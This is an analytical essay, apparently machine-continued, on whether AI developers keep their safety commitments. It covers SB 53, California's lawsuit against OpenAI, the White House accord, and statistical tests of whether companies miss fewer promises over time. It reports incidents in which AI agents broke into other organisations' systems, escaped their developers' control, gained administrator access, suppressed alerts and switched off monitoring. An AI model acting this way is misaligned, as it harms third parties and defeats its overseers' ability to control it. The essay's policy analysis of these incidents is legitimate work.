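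Like nuclear operators, AI companies can also face consequences for each other's failures. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, politicians called for rules that would bind the whole industry. But the nuclear operators were not racing each other, because each had a guaranteed territory, a protection that no regulator gives AI companies.

INPO's inspectors also knew what a well-run reactor looked like, while AI evaluators have no settled way to tell whether a model is dangerous. Teams such as METR's at Anthropic come closest to INPO's inspectors, but if a company ignores them, they have no equivalent of the NRC to turn to, since no American agency licenses frontier models.

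Perhaps the most important difference is that outsiders can see so little of what AI companies do. King and Lenox could test Responsible Care only because the law required chemical plants to report their emissions. They remarked that a study like theirs would be almost impossible in many industries, and AI is one of these. Nearly all the leading developers have also made similar promises, so there is no good comparison group of companies that haven't. If safety frameworks had as little effect as Responsible Care had on pollution, no one would find out for a long time.

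### What California can enforce

California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, is the first American state law aimed at the catastrophic risks of frontier models. It requires large developers to publish a safety framework, follow it and avoid misleading statements about whether they are following it. If a company breaks its own framework, the state's attorney general can take it to court. The law thus turns a voluntary commitment into a legal duty, but it lets each company decide which tests and safeguards to include.

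*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a report for the Carnegie Endowment, explains why the state trusts companies to design their own precautions but makes them disclose evidence and gives public bodies the power to verify what they say. Companies hold most of the relevant expertise, and a legislature that acts too early may fix bad rules in place. The report calls SB 53 a first step that should produce the knowledge needed for later laws. The report's position is close to the growing-pains reading, except that it doesn't leave verification to the companies.

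The weakness of the approach is that a company can change the text. SB 53 requires a developer that makes a significant change to publish the new version and its reasons, but it doesn't forbid a weaker version. Anthropic dropped its pause commitment in February 2026, almost two months after the law took effect. If the company had left the commitment in place and then ignored it, the attorney general might have had a case.

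The fine is also small, at most $1 million per violation. In the invented example, with a 50% chance of discovery, the state would have to prove 3,600 separate violations and win the maximum for each to make the $2 billion delay worthwhile through fines alone.

SB 53 may do more by exposing breaches. It protects whistleblowers and requires companies to report serious incidents to the state. If these measures raised the chance of discovery in the example from 50% to 90%, the company would accept a cost of up to about $361 million to keep a promise, compared with about $200 million before. Almost all of the increase comes from the greater risk to the company's reputation, so it depends on the public learning what the state has learned.

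### The incidents the law did not cover

The reporting rules had an early test in the summer of 2026. California said the Hugging Face attack did not meet SB 53's threshold for a report, according to *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026).

That could happen because of how the law defines incidents. Most of those it obliges companies to report involve death, injury or harm on a catastrophic scale. One category covers models that deceive their developer to escape its controls, but only if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows that a catastrophe has become materially more likely. The break-in hurt nobody, but it was the kind of warning a safety regulator would want, because it showed that a developer could lose control of its models.

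Investigators in aviation and nuclear power learn a great deal from near misses. A rule that applies only after someone is injured will not cover most near misses. The Carnegie report lists better reporting of serious incidents among the things California still has to arrange.

Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote SB 53, had earlier sponsored SB 1047, a stricter bill that would have required yearly outside audits. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in 2024 and signed the narrower SB 53 a year later. Wiener told Pho that this had been a mistake. It isn't clear that SB 1047 would have prevented the break-in, but an auditor might have examined OpenAI's test environment before the agents found its flaws.

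### Laws elsewhere

New York and Illinois have adopted laws similar to California's, which makes it harder for a company to avoid these duties. Under all three laws, the developer writes much of what the state enforces.

The European Union's AI Act goes further by directly requiring companies that provide the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce serious risks, regardless of their own policies. The EU can fine such a company up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, or €15 million if that is more. A company with sales of $40 billion could face a fine of up to $1.2 billion. In the invented example, this would raise the highest cost the company would accept from $200 million to $800 million. That would still not justify a $2 billion delay unless discovery were much more likely or the company's reputation were worth more.

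### California's case against OpenAI

On 16 November 2026 California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack and other incidents. The complaint's two claims, described in IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026), both rest on older and more general laws than SB 53.

The first claim uses the state's Unfair Competition Law, which bans unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. Bonta alleges that OpenAI misled the public about how safely it develops and tests its models, and let its agents enter other organisations' systems without permission. The second claim is that OpenAI's testing is a public nuisance, a legal term for something that endangers a community. The state argues that the possible harm to businesses, public institutions and internet users outweighs the social value of unsafe tests.

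According to the complaint, OpenAI told Bonta's office that it had lost control of agents during testing more than 80 times, though these were not 80 confirmed attacks. In one incident in June 2026, OpenAI's models allegedly obtained non-public data from Australian government websites. The state also says agents broke into OpenAI's own infrastructure and gained administrator-level access to critical systems.

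Bonta called the attack the predictable result of an internal culture that "prioritizes growth and rapid model development over safety and accountability", according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026). His office said the attack was "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI had chosen to test models it knew to be dangerous in a flawed and exploitable environment, without proper oversight.

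OpenAI has so far answered only in the press. Its spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, said the suit appeared to single out the company over a challenge that every major AI lab had identified. In Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026), he also pointed to the company's work since July, including detailed technical and independent reports, stronger safeguards and a framework for spotting agents that act against their instructions.

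His first point is a growing-pains defence, and it has some force because Anthropic's models had also broken into other organisations. But rivals under the same commercial pressure would make the same mistakes, so the fact that every lab has the problem is weak evidence about its cause. His second point is better because the company can show new safeguards. Bonta replies in the complaint that OpenAI's agents could still suppress alerts and switch off monitoring, a weakness OpenAI disclosed in October.

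No court has ruled on these allegations, and an attorney general has his own reasons to describe a company's conduct in the worst light. Still, the case could give OpenAI's safety promises legal force whether or not SB 53 covers them. Those promises would become part of the offence if a court found that the company told the public its testing was safe when it knew otherwise.

The fines alone would matter little to OpenAI. The state is asking for $2,500 per violation from each defendant, so 80 violations would cost each of them $200,000. A court could count violations differently, especially if it decided that OpenAI had misled a large number of people. The more serious threats are court orders to give up profits from the alleged misconduct and to change how the company works. Engadget's *California sues OpenAI after that Hugging Face rogue hacking incident* (2026) says the state wants to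 make OpenAI introduce monitoring systems and secure test environments. OpenAI would find such an order much harder to rewrite than a safety framework.

California earns a great deal from the AI industry, so it isn't a disinterested enforcer. The Los Angeles Times reports that the state attracted $366 billion in AI-related venture capital in 2026, half of it linked to OpenAI and Anthropic, and that this helped turn its budget deficit into a surplus. Bonta sued anyway, which counts against the fear that a state would never confront its most valuable companies, but he did so four months after a well-publicised attack. A test of outside enforcement would be whether the state acts as firmly over a failure that gets little publicity.

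### The White House accord

The federal government has relied on another promise, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence of September 2026. The accord succeeds the 2023 commitments, which all six of its signatories except xAI had also made.

The accord, titled "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities", contains four duties, according to the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank. A company must have robust internal controls to monitor what its models can do and how they behave. It must give an internal team the power to put those controls into practice. An external auditor must assess whether the company has done both, and an independent board committee must oversee the team and study the auditor's findings.

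Like the 2023 commitments, the accord is voluntary and sets no penalties. The 2023 commitments listed activities, such as red-teaming a model or publishing a report on it, while the accord is mainly about how a company organises itself. This fills a gap, because Stelling and colleagues had found that most safety frameworks did not cover internal audit, and the 2023 commitments did not provide for an auditor.

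But the accord has the same weakness as the later version of Responsible Care. The auditor checks whether a company has a system of controls, but the accord sets no standard for how safe the models must be. The company also chooses its own auditor. The comparison below includes only the main form of checking in each scheme.

| Scheme | Who checks | What they check | What can follow a failure |
|---|---|---|---|
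| Responsible Care until 2005 | The company itself | Progress on management practices | Expulsion, at least in theory |
| Responsible Care from 2005 | Independent auditors | The management system | Loss of the certificate |
| INPO | Inspectors from the industry's institute | How the plant is run | Higher premiums, or a shutdown by the NRC |
| SB 53 | California's authorities | Whether the company follows its own framework | Up to $1 million per violation |
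| White House accord | An auditor the company chooses | Internal controls and the team behind them | Nothing stated |

Of these, only INPO combined expert inspection of the actual work with an authority that could stop that work. It is also the only one that the main scholar who studied it judged highly successful.

### Whether the FTC could enforce a promise

The Cato Institute thinks the accord may be stronger than it looks. It relays an argument that public commitments would allow the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which protects American consumers, to punish companies that fail to keep them. Federal law forbids companies to deceive the public, and a company that announces robust controls, wins customers on that basis and never builds them may have broken this law. On this view, a voluntary promise can be enforced because a company that chooses to make one may not mislead the public with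 it.

Cato also expects the auditors' reports to help courts decide, after something goes wrong, whether a company was reckless or had an accident despite following good practice. The accord might also become the standard of care that courts expect even from companies that never signed it, though Cato admits that this would take lawsuits and time.

The argument is sound but limited, and Bonta's first claim applies the same idea under state law. The FTC would have to show what the company had promised, and "robust" is open to dispute. Cato itself asks who would decide whether a company's controls count as robust. The FTC also generally can't fine a company for a first deceptive promise. It has to obtain an order first and can then seek fines if the company breaks it. A company could therefore expect to pay little for its first breach.

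Cato worries more that the government has too much freedom. The accord doesn't say which sanctions officials may use or when. They could sue, or use export controls to keep a company's models off the market, which Cato says has already happened to Anthropic. An administration could use that power against a company it disliked for other reasons. Short and Toffel's results suggest another reason for concern, since companies followed through more reliably under steady inspection than under threat.

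Treating promises as enforceable may also change what companies are willing to promise. If only precise commitments can lead to lawsuits, lawyers will prefer vague ones. A company that openly withdraws a commitment before breaking it has also deceived nobody. SB 53 partly solves this problem by requiring large developers to publish a framework, but they can still write an undemanding one and follow it exactly.

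## Which observations would settle the dispute

If a company keeps only easy promises, the public still won't know what it would do if safety became expensive. To settle the dispute, people need to look for more revealing events and say in advance how likely each event is under the two readings.

### How far one event should change a reader's mind

The ratio of P(fact | structural) to P(fact | growing pains) has an exact use. Someone who learns the fact should multiply their odds on the structural reading by it:

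new odds = old odds × P(fact | structural) / P(fact | growing pains).

The probabilities in this example are invented. A reader starts by giving the structural and growing-pains readings a 50% chance each. Then a leading company drops its pause commitment, which the reader thinks had a 60% chance of happening under the structural reading and a 30% chance under growing pains. Because the event was twice as likely under the structural reading, the odds become 2 to 1 in favor of that reading, which is a probability of 67%.

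Next, a company pauses training after an incident. The reader gives this a 0.3 chance under the structural reading and a 0.6 chance under the growing-pains reading. The ratio is 0.5, so the odds return to even.

Now suppose that a leading company, under no pressure from a scandal or a law, delays a model because it has reached one of the company's own thresholds and the safeguards aren't ready. The reader gives such a delay a 0.05 chance under the structural reading and 0.4 under growing pains. The ratio is 0.125, so the odds for the structural reading fall to 1 to 8, and its probability drops from 50% to about 11%. Moving the reader that far would take three independent pauses after incidents.

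Going ahead in the same situation would be weaker evidence in the other direction. Its probability is 0.95 under the structural reading and 0.6 under the growing-pains reading, so one case would raise the structural reading from 50% to only 61%. Three independent cases would raise it to 80%.

Someone who thinks a reputation for caution is very valuable might put the chance of an unforced delay under the structural reading at 20% instead of 5%. The delay would then lower the probability of that reading only to 33%.

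### Why linked events must not count twice

A reader can multiply ratios like this only if the events are independent under each reading. For two linked events A and B, the correct rule is

P(A and B | reading) = P(A | reading) × P(B | A, reading).

In its February 2026 rewrite, for example, Anthropic dropped both its pause commitment and its requirement for state-proof security. The second change adds little evidence, because a company that has dropped the first promise will probably drop the second whichever reading is right. Suppose the chance of this is 0.9 under the structural reading and 0.8 under growing pains. The second change then has a likelihood ratio of only 1.125. If the first has a ratio of 2, a reader who starts at even odds reaches 69% for the structural reading. Giving both changes a ratio of 2 would raise that to 80%.

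Counting related events as independent evidence can also favour the growing-pains reading. OpenAI and Anthropic made five costly safety decisions in August and September 2026. If each decision were half as likely under the structural reading as under growing pains, treating the five as independent would lower the probability of the structural reading from 50% to 3%. But most of them followed the same series of break-ins, so they are closer to one piece of evidence than to five.

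### Testing whether misses are becoming rarer

The growing-pains reading predicts that AI companies will miss promises less often over time. Engineers have a standard way to test for this kind of decline in machine failures. They record when a machine fails, fix the cause each time, and check whether the time between failures grows.

The test uses a power-law model named after Larry Crow, in which the expected number of failures by time t is

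N(t) = λt^β.

JMP's *Crow AMSAA* (2026), a guide to statistical software, gives the failure rate at time t as λβt^(β−1), where λ sets the overall scale and β determines the trend. The rate is constant if β is 1, falls if β is below 1, and rises if β is above 1.

For a company's promises, t should count opportunities instead of months, since far more promises may fall due in one year than in another.

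Suppose that an invented company has 40 opportunities of similar difficulty and misses the 2nd, 5th, 9th, 16th and 30th. To estimate β, one divides the number of misses by the sum of ln(40/t), where t is the position of each miss:

| Missed opportunity | ln(40/t) |
|---|---|
| 2nd | 2.996 |
| 5th | 2.079 |
| 9th | 1.492 |
| 16th | 0.916 |
| 30th | 0.288 |
| Sum | 7.771 |

This gives β = 5 / 7.771, or about 0.64. In the fitted model, the chance of a miss falls from about 13% at the tenth opportunity to 8% at the fortieth. *Power law (Duane) model*, from the US standards agency NIST, measures improvement as 1 minus β and gives 0.3 to 0.6 as typical in industrial tests. The invented company's improvement, 0.36, would be within the normal range for a machine.

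But five misses are too few for a precise estimate. ReliaWiki's *Crow-AMSAA Confidence Bounds* describes Crow's method for calculating confidence bounds, which uses the chi-squared distribution. With five misses, the method multiplies the estimate by 0.325 and 2.048, so the 95% interval for β runs from about 0.21, which would mean the company has improved dramatically, to 1.32, which would mean it is getting worse.

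If the estimate stayed at 0.64, the interval would not fall entirely below 1 until the company had missed 16 promises, which would take about 240 opportunities at that rate of improvement. Pooling the records of four companies like this one would give 20 misses, enough to narrow the interval to roughly 0.39 to 0.95. This assumes that the companies improve at the same rate and that their misses are independent, which is doubtful for companies that copy and race each other.

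Within a few years, model cards and scheduled tests might provide enough cases to settle the dispute. Companies decide whether to delay a model much less often, so anyone arguing about those decisions has to rely on individual events.

### The observations that would count most

The table lists five observations that could separate the readings. None would be conclusive alone.

| Observation | Favours the structural reading if | Favours growing pains if |
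|---|---|---|
| A model crosses a threshold before safeguards are ready, with no incident or law pressing the company | The company goes ahead, changes the threshold or exempts the model | The company delays until the safeguards are ready |
| Goals in Anthropic's Roadmap come due | Anthropic lowers or drops the hard ones | Anthropic meets them as first written and sets harder ones |
| The law covers some duties but not others | Companies improve only on the legal duties | They improve on both at a similar pace |
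| Outside evaluators reach an unfavourable conclusion | The company withholds it or the evidence behind it | The company lets them publish enough for others to check |
| A leading company proposes a rule for the whole industry | It follows a weaker rule until rivals are bound too | It follows the proposed rule already |

Anthropic may have crossed one of its own thresholds, which is roughly a doubling of the pace of AI progress. METR estimated in November that the abilities of Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, read her colleagues' report and Anthropic's policy and thought the company seemed to have crossed the threshold already (quoted in Mowshowitz, *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*). Anthropic could reasonably disagree, since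 METR attributed most, but not all, of the acceleration to AI.

Even if Cotra is right, Anthropic's current policy might not require a delay, so observers should also ask what the old policy would have required.

Whether Anthropic meets its roadmap goals will be better evidence about its competence than about its willingness to make sacrifices. The goals include keeping central records of its critical development work, using AI to search them for suspicious behaviour, and publishing proposals for laws that become stricter as risks grow. These take effort but don't obviously require the company to delay a model. If Anthropic meets the goals, supporters of the structural reading can say they expected it to. If it lowers them without good reason, the growing-pains reading will be harder to defend, because the company chose goals it considered achievable.

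For legal duties, the comparison should cover the periods before and after a law takes effect. A company's miss rate might fall from 30% to 10% on legal duties and from 30% to 25% on similar voluntary ones. If the two groups would otherwise have followed the same trend, the law accounts for 15 points of the improvement and experience for the other five.

The two groups may not be similar, though. Mowshowitz points out in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Anthropic wrote a compliance framework for SB 53 separate from its own safety policy. A company can put its easier promises in the legal document and then keep them because they are easy. The fairest comparison would use duties that legislators chose themselves, such as reporting incidents. Stelling and colleagues also note that it is unclear what counts as violating a framework under SB 53. Someone would have to define a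 violation before counting any.

**Unfavourable findings.** The evidence so far is mixed. In May, METR (2026) published a review of the section on automated research in Anthropic's February Risk Report. It concluded that the report did not adequately support its conclusion, partly because it relied on a staff survey with too small a sample and badly framed questions. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part in the assessment for METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), which covered the risks from AI agents working inside the companies. METR said that nothing the companies had removed was important to its conclusions, apart from exceptions it identified.

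By contrast, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR could still publish its main conclusions about risk and tell readers which ones depended on hidden evidence.

Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, accepted that the cuts made METR's work harder to check. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reports his explanation that the details were commercially sensitive and could help other developers go faster. A careful company and a secretive one could both give that reason, so a better test would be whether a company removes unfavourable findings more often than equally sensitive favourable ones. Only the evaluators have seen both kinds, so they would have to publish the counts.

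McCandlish also promised a report within weeks on how fast AI was progressing at Anthropic and where the company stood relative to its own policy. If the report's conclusion about the threshold differs from Cotra's, outsiders will need enough evidence to judge which is right.

**Rules for everyone.** Peter Wildeford has proposed a similar test. If Anthropic doesn't meet the standards it recommends for the whole industry, at least while it is ahead, he would take that as a sign that its experiment in governing itself has largely failed. Mowshowitz repeated the test in his review of version 3.0.

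For example, Dario Amodei said at the end of November that Anthropic would wait 14 days after training a frontier model before using it for research on making future models more capable. Lotz calls the waiting period experimental in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (2026). But Amodei wants a law requiring every frontier developer to wait 60 to 90 days, according to *Same Song, New Ticker*, a critical blog post by Tech Trenches.

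Anthropic therefore accepts less than a quarter of the delay it thinks everyone should face. A collective action problem would produce this gap. If Anthropic extended its own wait to 60 days without a law requiring it, that would considerably strengthen the growing-pains reading.

### Anthropic's delay in November

In the same essay, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining, the long initial stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks. This is closer to the decisive case. Lotz reports that Amodei wanted time to secure the model weights and improve alignment, and that he denied reacting to any security incident.

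During that time, the company was moving more than 100 additional employees to safety projects and set up highly restricted computing clusters for its most sensitive models, according to Mathur in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*. It also found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems.

Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" because the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. But Anthropic was still releasing products. Tech Trenches notes that new versions of Anthropic's Fable and Mythos models came out on 9 November, ten days before the company's stock market listing. The share price rose by about 7% on the morning of the announcement. An index was adding the stock that day, which forced some funds to buy it, so the rise doesn't show that investors welcomed the delay, but it does make it harder to argue that they saw the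 delay as a great sacrifice.

Outsiders also can't check the dates, because they never saw the original schedule and Anthropic decides when the work is finished. Tech Trenches does think the company changed its schedule. Anthropic had told investors in a filing on 26 October that it was delaying a new model by more than a month, and a false statement in that filing could have legal consequences.

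The delay was also an imperfect test of whether Anthropic follows its own rules. The company had raised the standard it wanted to meet before training, so no published threshold would have shown that a delay was due. It also acted after a summer of break-ins across the industry and while it was preparing to sell shares. Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* describes continuing pressure on the company to satisfy Wall Street while maintaining its safety values.

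For these reasons, 0.05 and 0.4 would be the wrong probabilities for this delay. A reader might instead choose 0.3 under the structural reading and 0.5 under growing pains, which would lower the probability of the structural reading from 50% to about 38%. METR's team inside Anthropic could strengthen the evidence by confirming the original date and checking whether the security work needed the extra time.

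Anthropic's treatment of Mythos might be better evidence. Amodei said in October that the company had held the model back for four months (Constantin, 2026, *I take responsibility*). Tech Trenches adds that the delay ran from February to June and that Amodei thought it had probably used up much of a several-month lead. Anthropic therefore began the delay before the summer's scandals, and the model's skill at finding software flaws threatened many people outside the company.

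But Amodei gave this account months later, while answering a critic. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Mowshowitz accepts that the choices Amodei listed were costly, but thinks that other considerations forced several of them, sometimes in ways the public couldn't see. Records from February showing that Anthropic was free to release Mythos and decided not to would strongly favour the growing-pains reading.

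### The records that outsiders need

Someone outside the companies should keep a public register of commitments. Each entry would need:

- the exact wording, the date of the promise, and every later change with the reason for it
- the event or date that makes the promise fall due
- an estimate of the cost, made before anyone knows whether the company will keep it
- whether a law covers the duty, and whether an incident or a close competitor is putting pressure on the company
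- the outcome, who confirmed it, and the dates on which any lapse happened and became public

The exact wording matters because most of the frameworks Stelling and colleagues studied use phrases such as "may consider" for important decisions, including pauses. The researchers also warn that without a log of changes and reasons, outsiders can't easily tell whether a company has adapted a promise or weakened it.

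A partial log of policy changes isn't enough. When Anthropic dropped its promise to define ASL-4 early, its main version history did not explicitly mention the change, but a marked-up document on the same page did. Lovely had to correct his article, *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments*, to acknowledge that document.

Unreported lapses could reverse the result of the statistical test. Suppose the invented company also missed its 24th and 37th opportunities but told nobody. Including these misses raises the estimate of β from 0.64 to 0.84, so most of the apparent improvement disappears. If the hidden misses were the 1st and 3rd instead, β would be about 0.50, and the company would have improved more than its public record suggests.

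Late reporting usually makes a company look as if it is improving, because recent lapses are the most likely to be missing. Google's Gemini broke into three companies during a test in May 2026, but Google disclosed this only on 18 September, after the Wall Street Journal asked about it. KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* includes the case in a timeline of the year's incidents. Anyone comparing developers in August would have judged Google's record too favorably. Researchers should therefore list each lapse under the date it happened and leave the latest six months or so out of the trend.

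A thorough search can distort the record in the other direction. Anthropic found its three break-ins by reviewing 141,000 test runs, and a less careful company might have found none.

Random inspections would help correct for both problems. If inspectors checked 20 of a company's 40 opportunities at random and found four misses, two of which the company had reported, then perhaps half its misses were going unreported. This estimate would be rough with so few cases, but inspectors could repeat the exercise every year. SB 53 could provide some of the data if California improved its rules for reporting incidents.

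### A mixed view

The two readings could be right about different promises. Companies may be getting better at procedural duties, such as running tests on schedule and publishing reports, but not at costly ones, such as delaying a valuable model while a competitor catches up.

Tech Trenches' *Anthropic Kept Every Promise It Could Afford* comes close to this position. It describes most of Anthropic's original policy as process and the pause commitment as its only brake, which the company removed once it became a disadvantage. Mowshowitz likewise reported in April, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, that many people now expected Anthropic to make some effort but do nothing that would much interfere with its business plans.

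The mixed view and the structural reading both predict that companies will keep promises that require little sacrifice. But the mixed view says that companies miss some of these promises out of inexperience and learn to keep them. If incentives explain everything, companies should keep them from the start or miss them at a steady rate. A test of all three views has to follow both these promises and more demanding ones at the same companies, without legal pressure.

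| Misses on procedural duties | Misses on costly duties | View it favours |
|---|---|---|
| Become rarer | Become rarer | Growing pains |
| Become rarer | Stay as common or increase | Mixed |
| Stay as common or increase | Stay as common or increase | Structural |
| Stay as common or increase | Become rarer | None of the three |

The last result would suggest that something outside these views had changed, such as the price of computing or the strength of competition.

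Adding a third view changes the calculation. Suppose a reader considers all three equally likely and then learns that companies are publishing better reports and finishing more tests on time. The reader thinks this had a 20% chance of happening if the structural reading is right, and a 70% chance if either of the others is. The probability of the structural reading then falls from 33% to 12.5%, while growing pains and the mixed view each rise to about 44%. More evidence of this kind wouldn't help the reader choose between those two, because it is equally likely under both.

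To confirm the mixed view, researchers would need to find both patterns at several companies. On procedural duties, the whole interval for β would lie below 1, even where no law applies. On costly duties, companies would repeatedly go ahead without the safeguards they promised, or withdraw the promise first. The evidence would be especially convincing if the same company did both in the same year, for example by publishing every Risk Report on time but releasing a model that had crossed a threshold without having its safeguards ready.

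Observers should use the cost estimates from the register, so that nobody can call a duty costly just because a company missed it. If experience later lowers the cost of a duty enough for companies to meet it, as happened to some extent with Anthropic's filters, that should count as evidence for the growing-pains reading.

Security could provide the clearest evidence against the mixed view. If inspectors found that Anthropic had protected its models against theft by states, even though no law required it and a competitor was close behind, the company would have met one of the most demanding duties it dropped in version 3.0.
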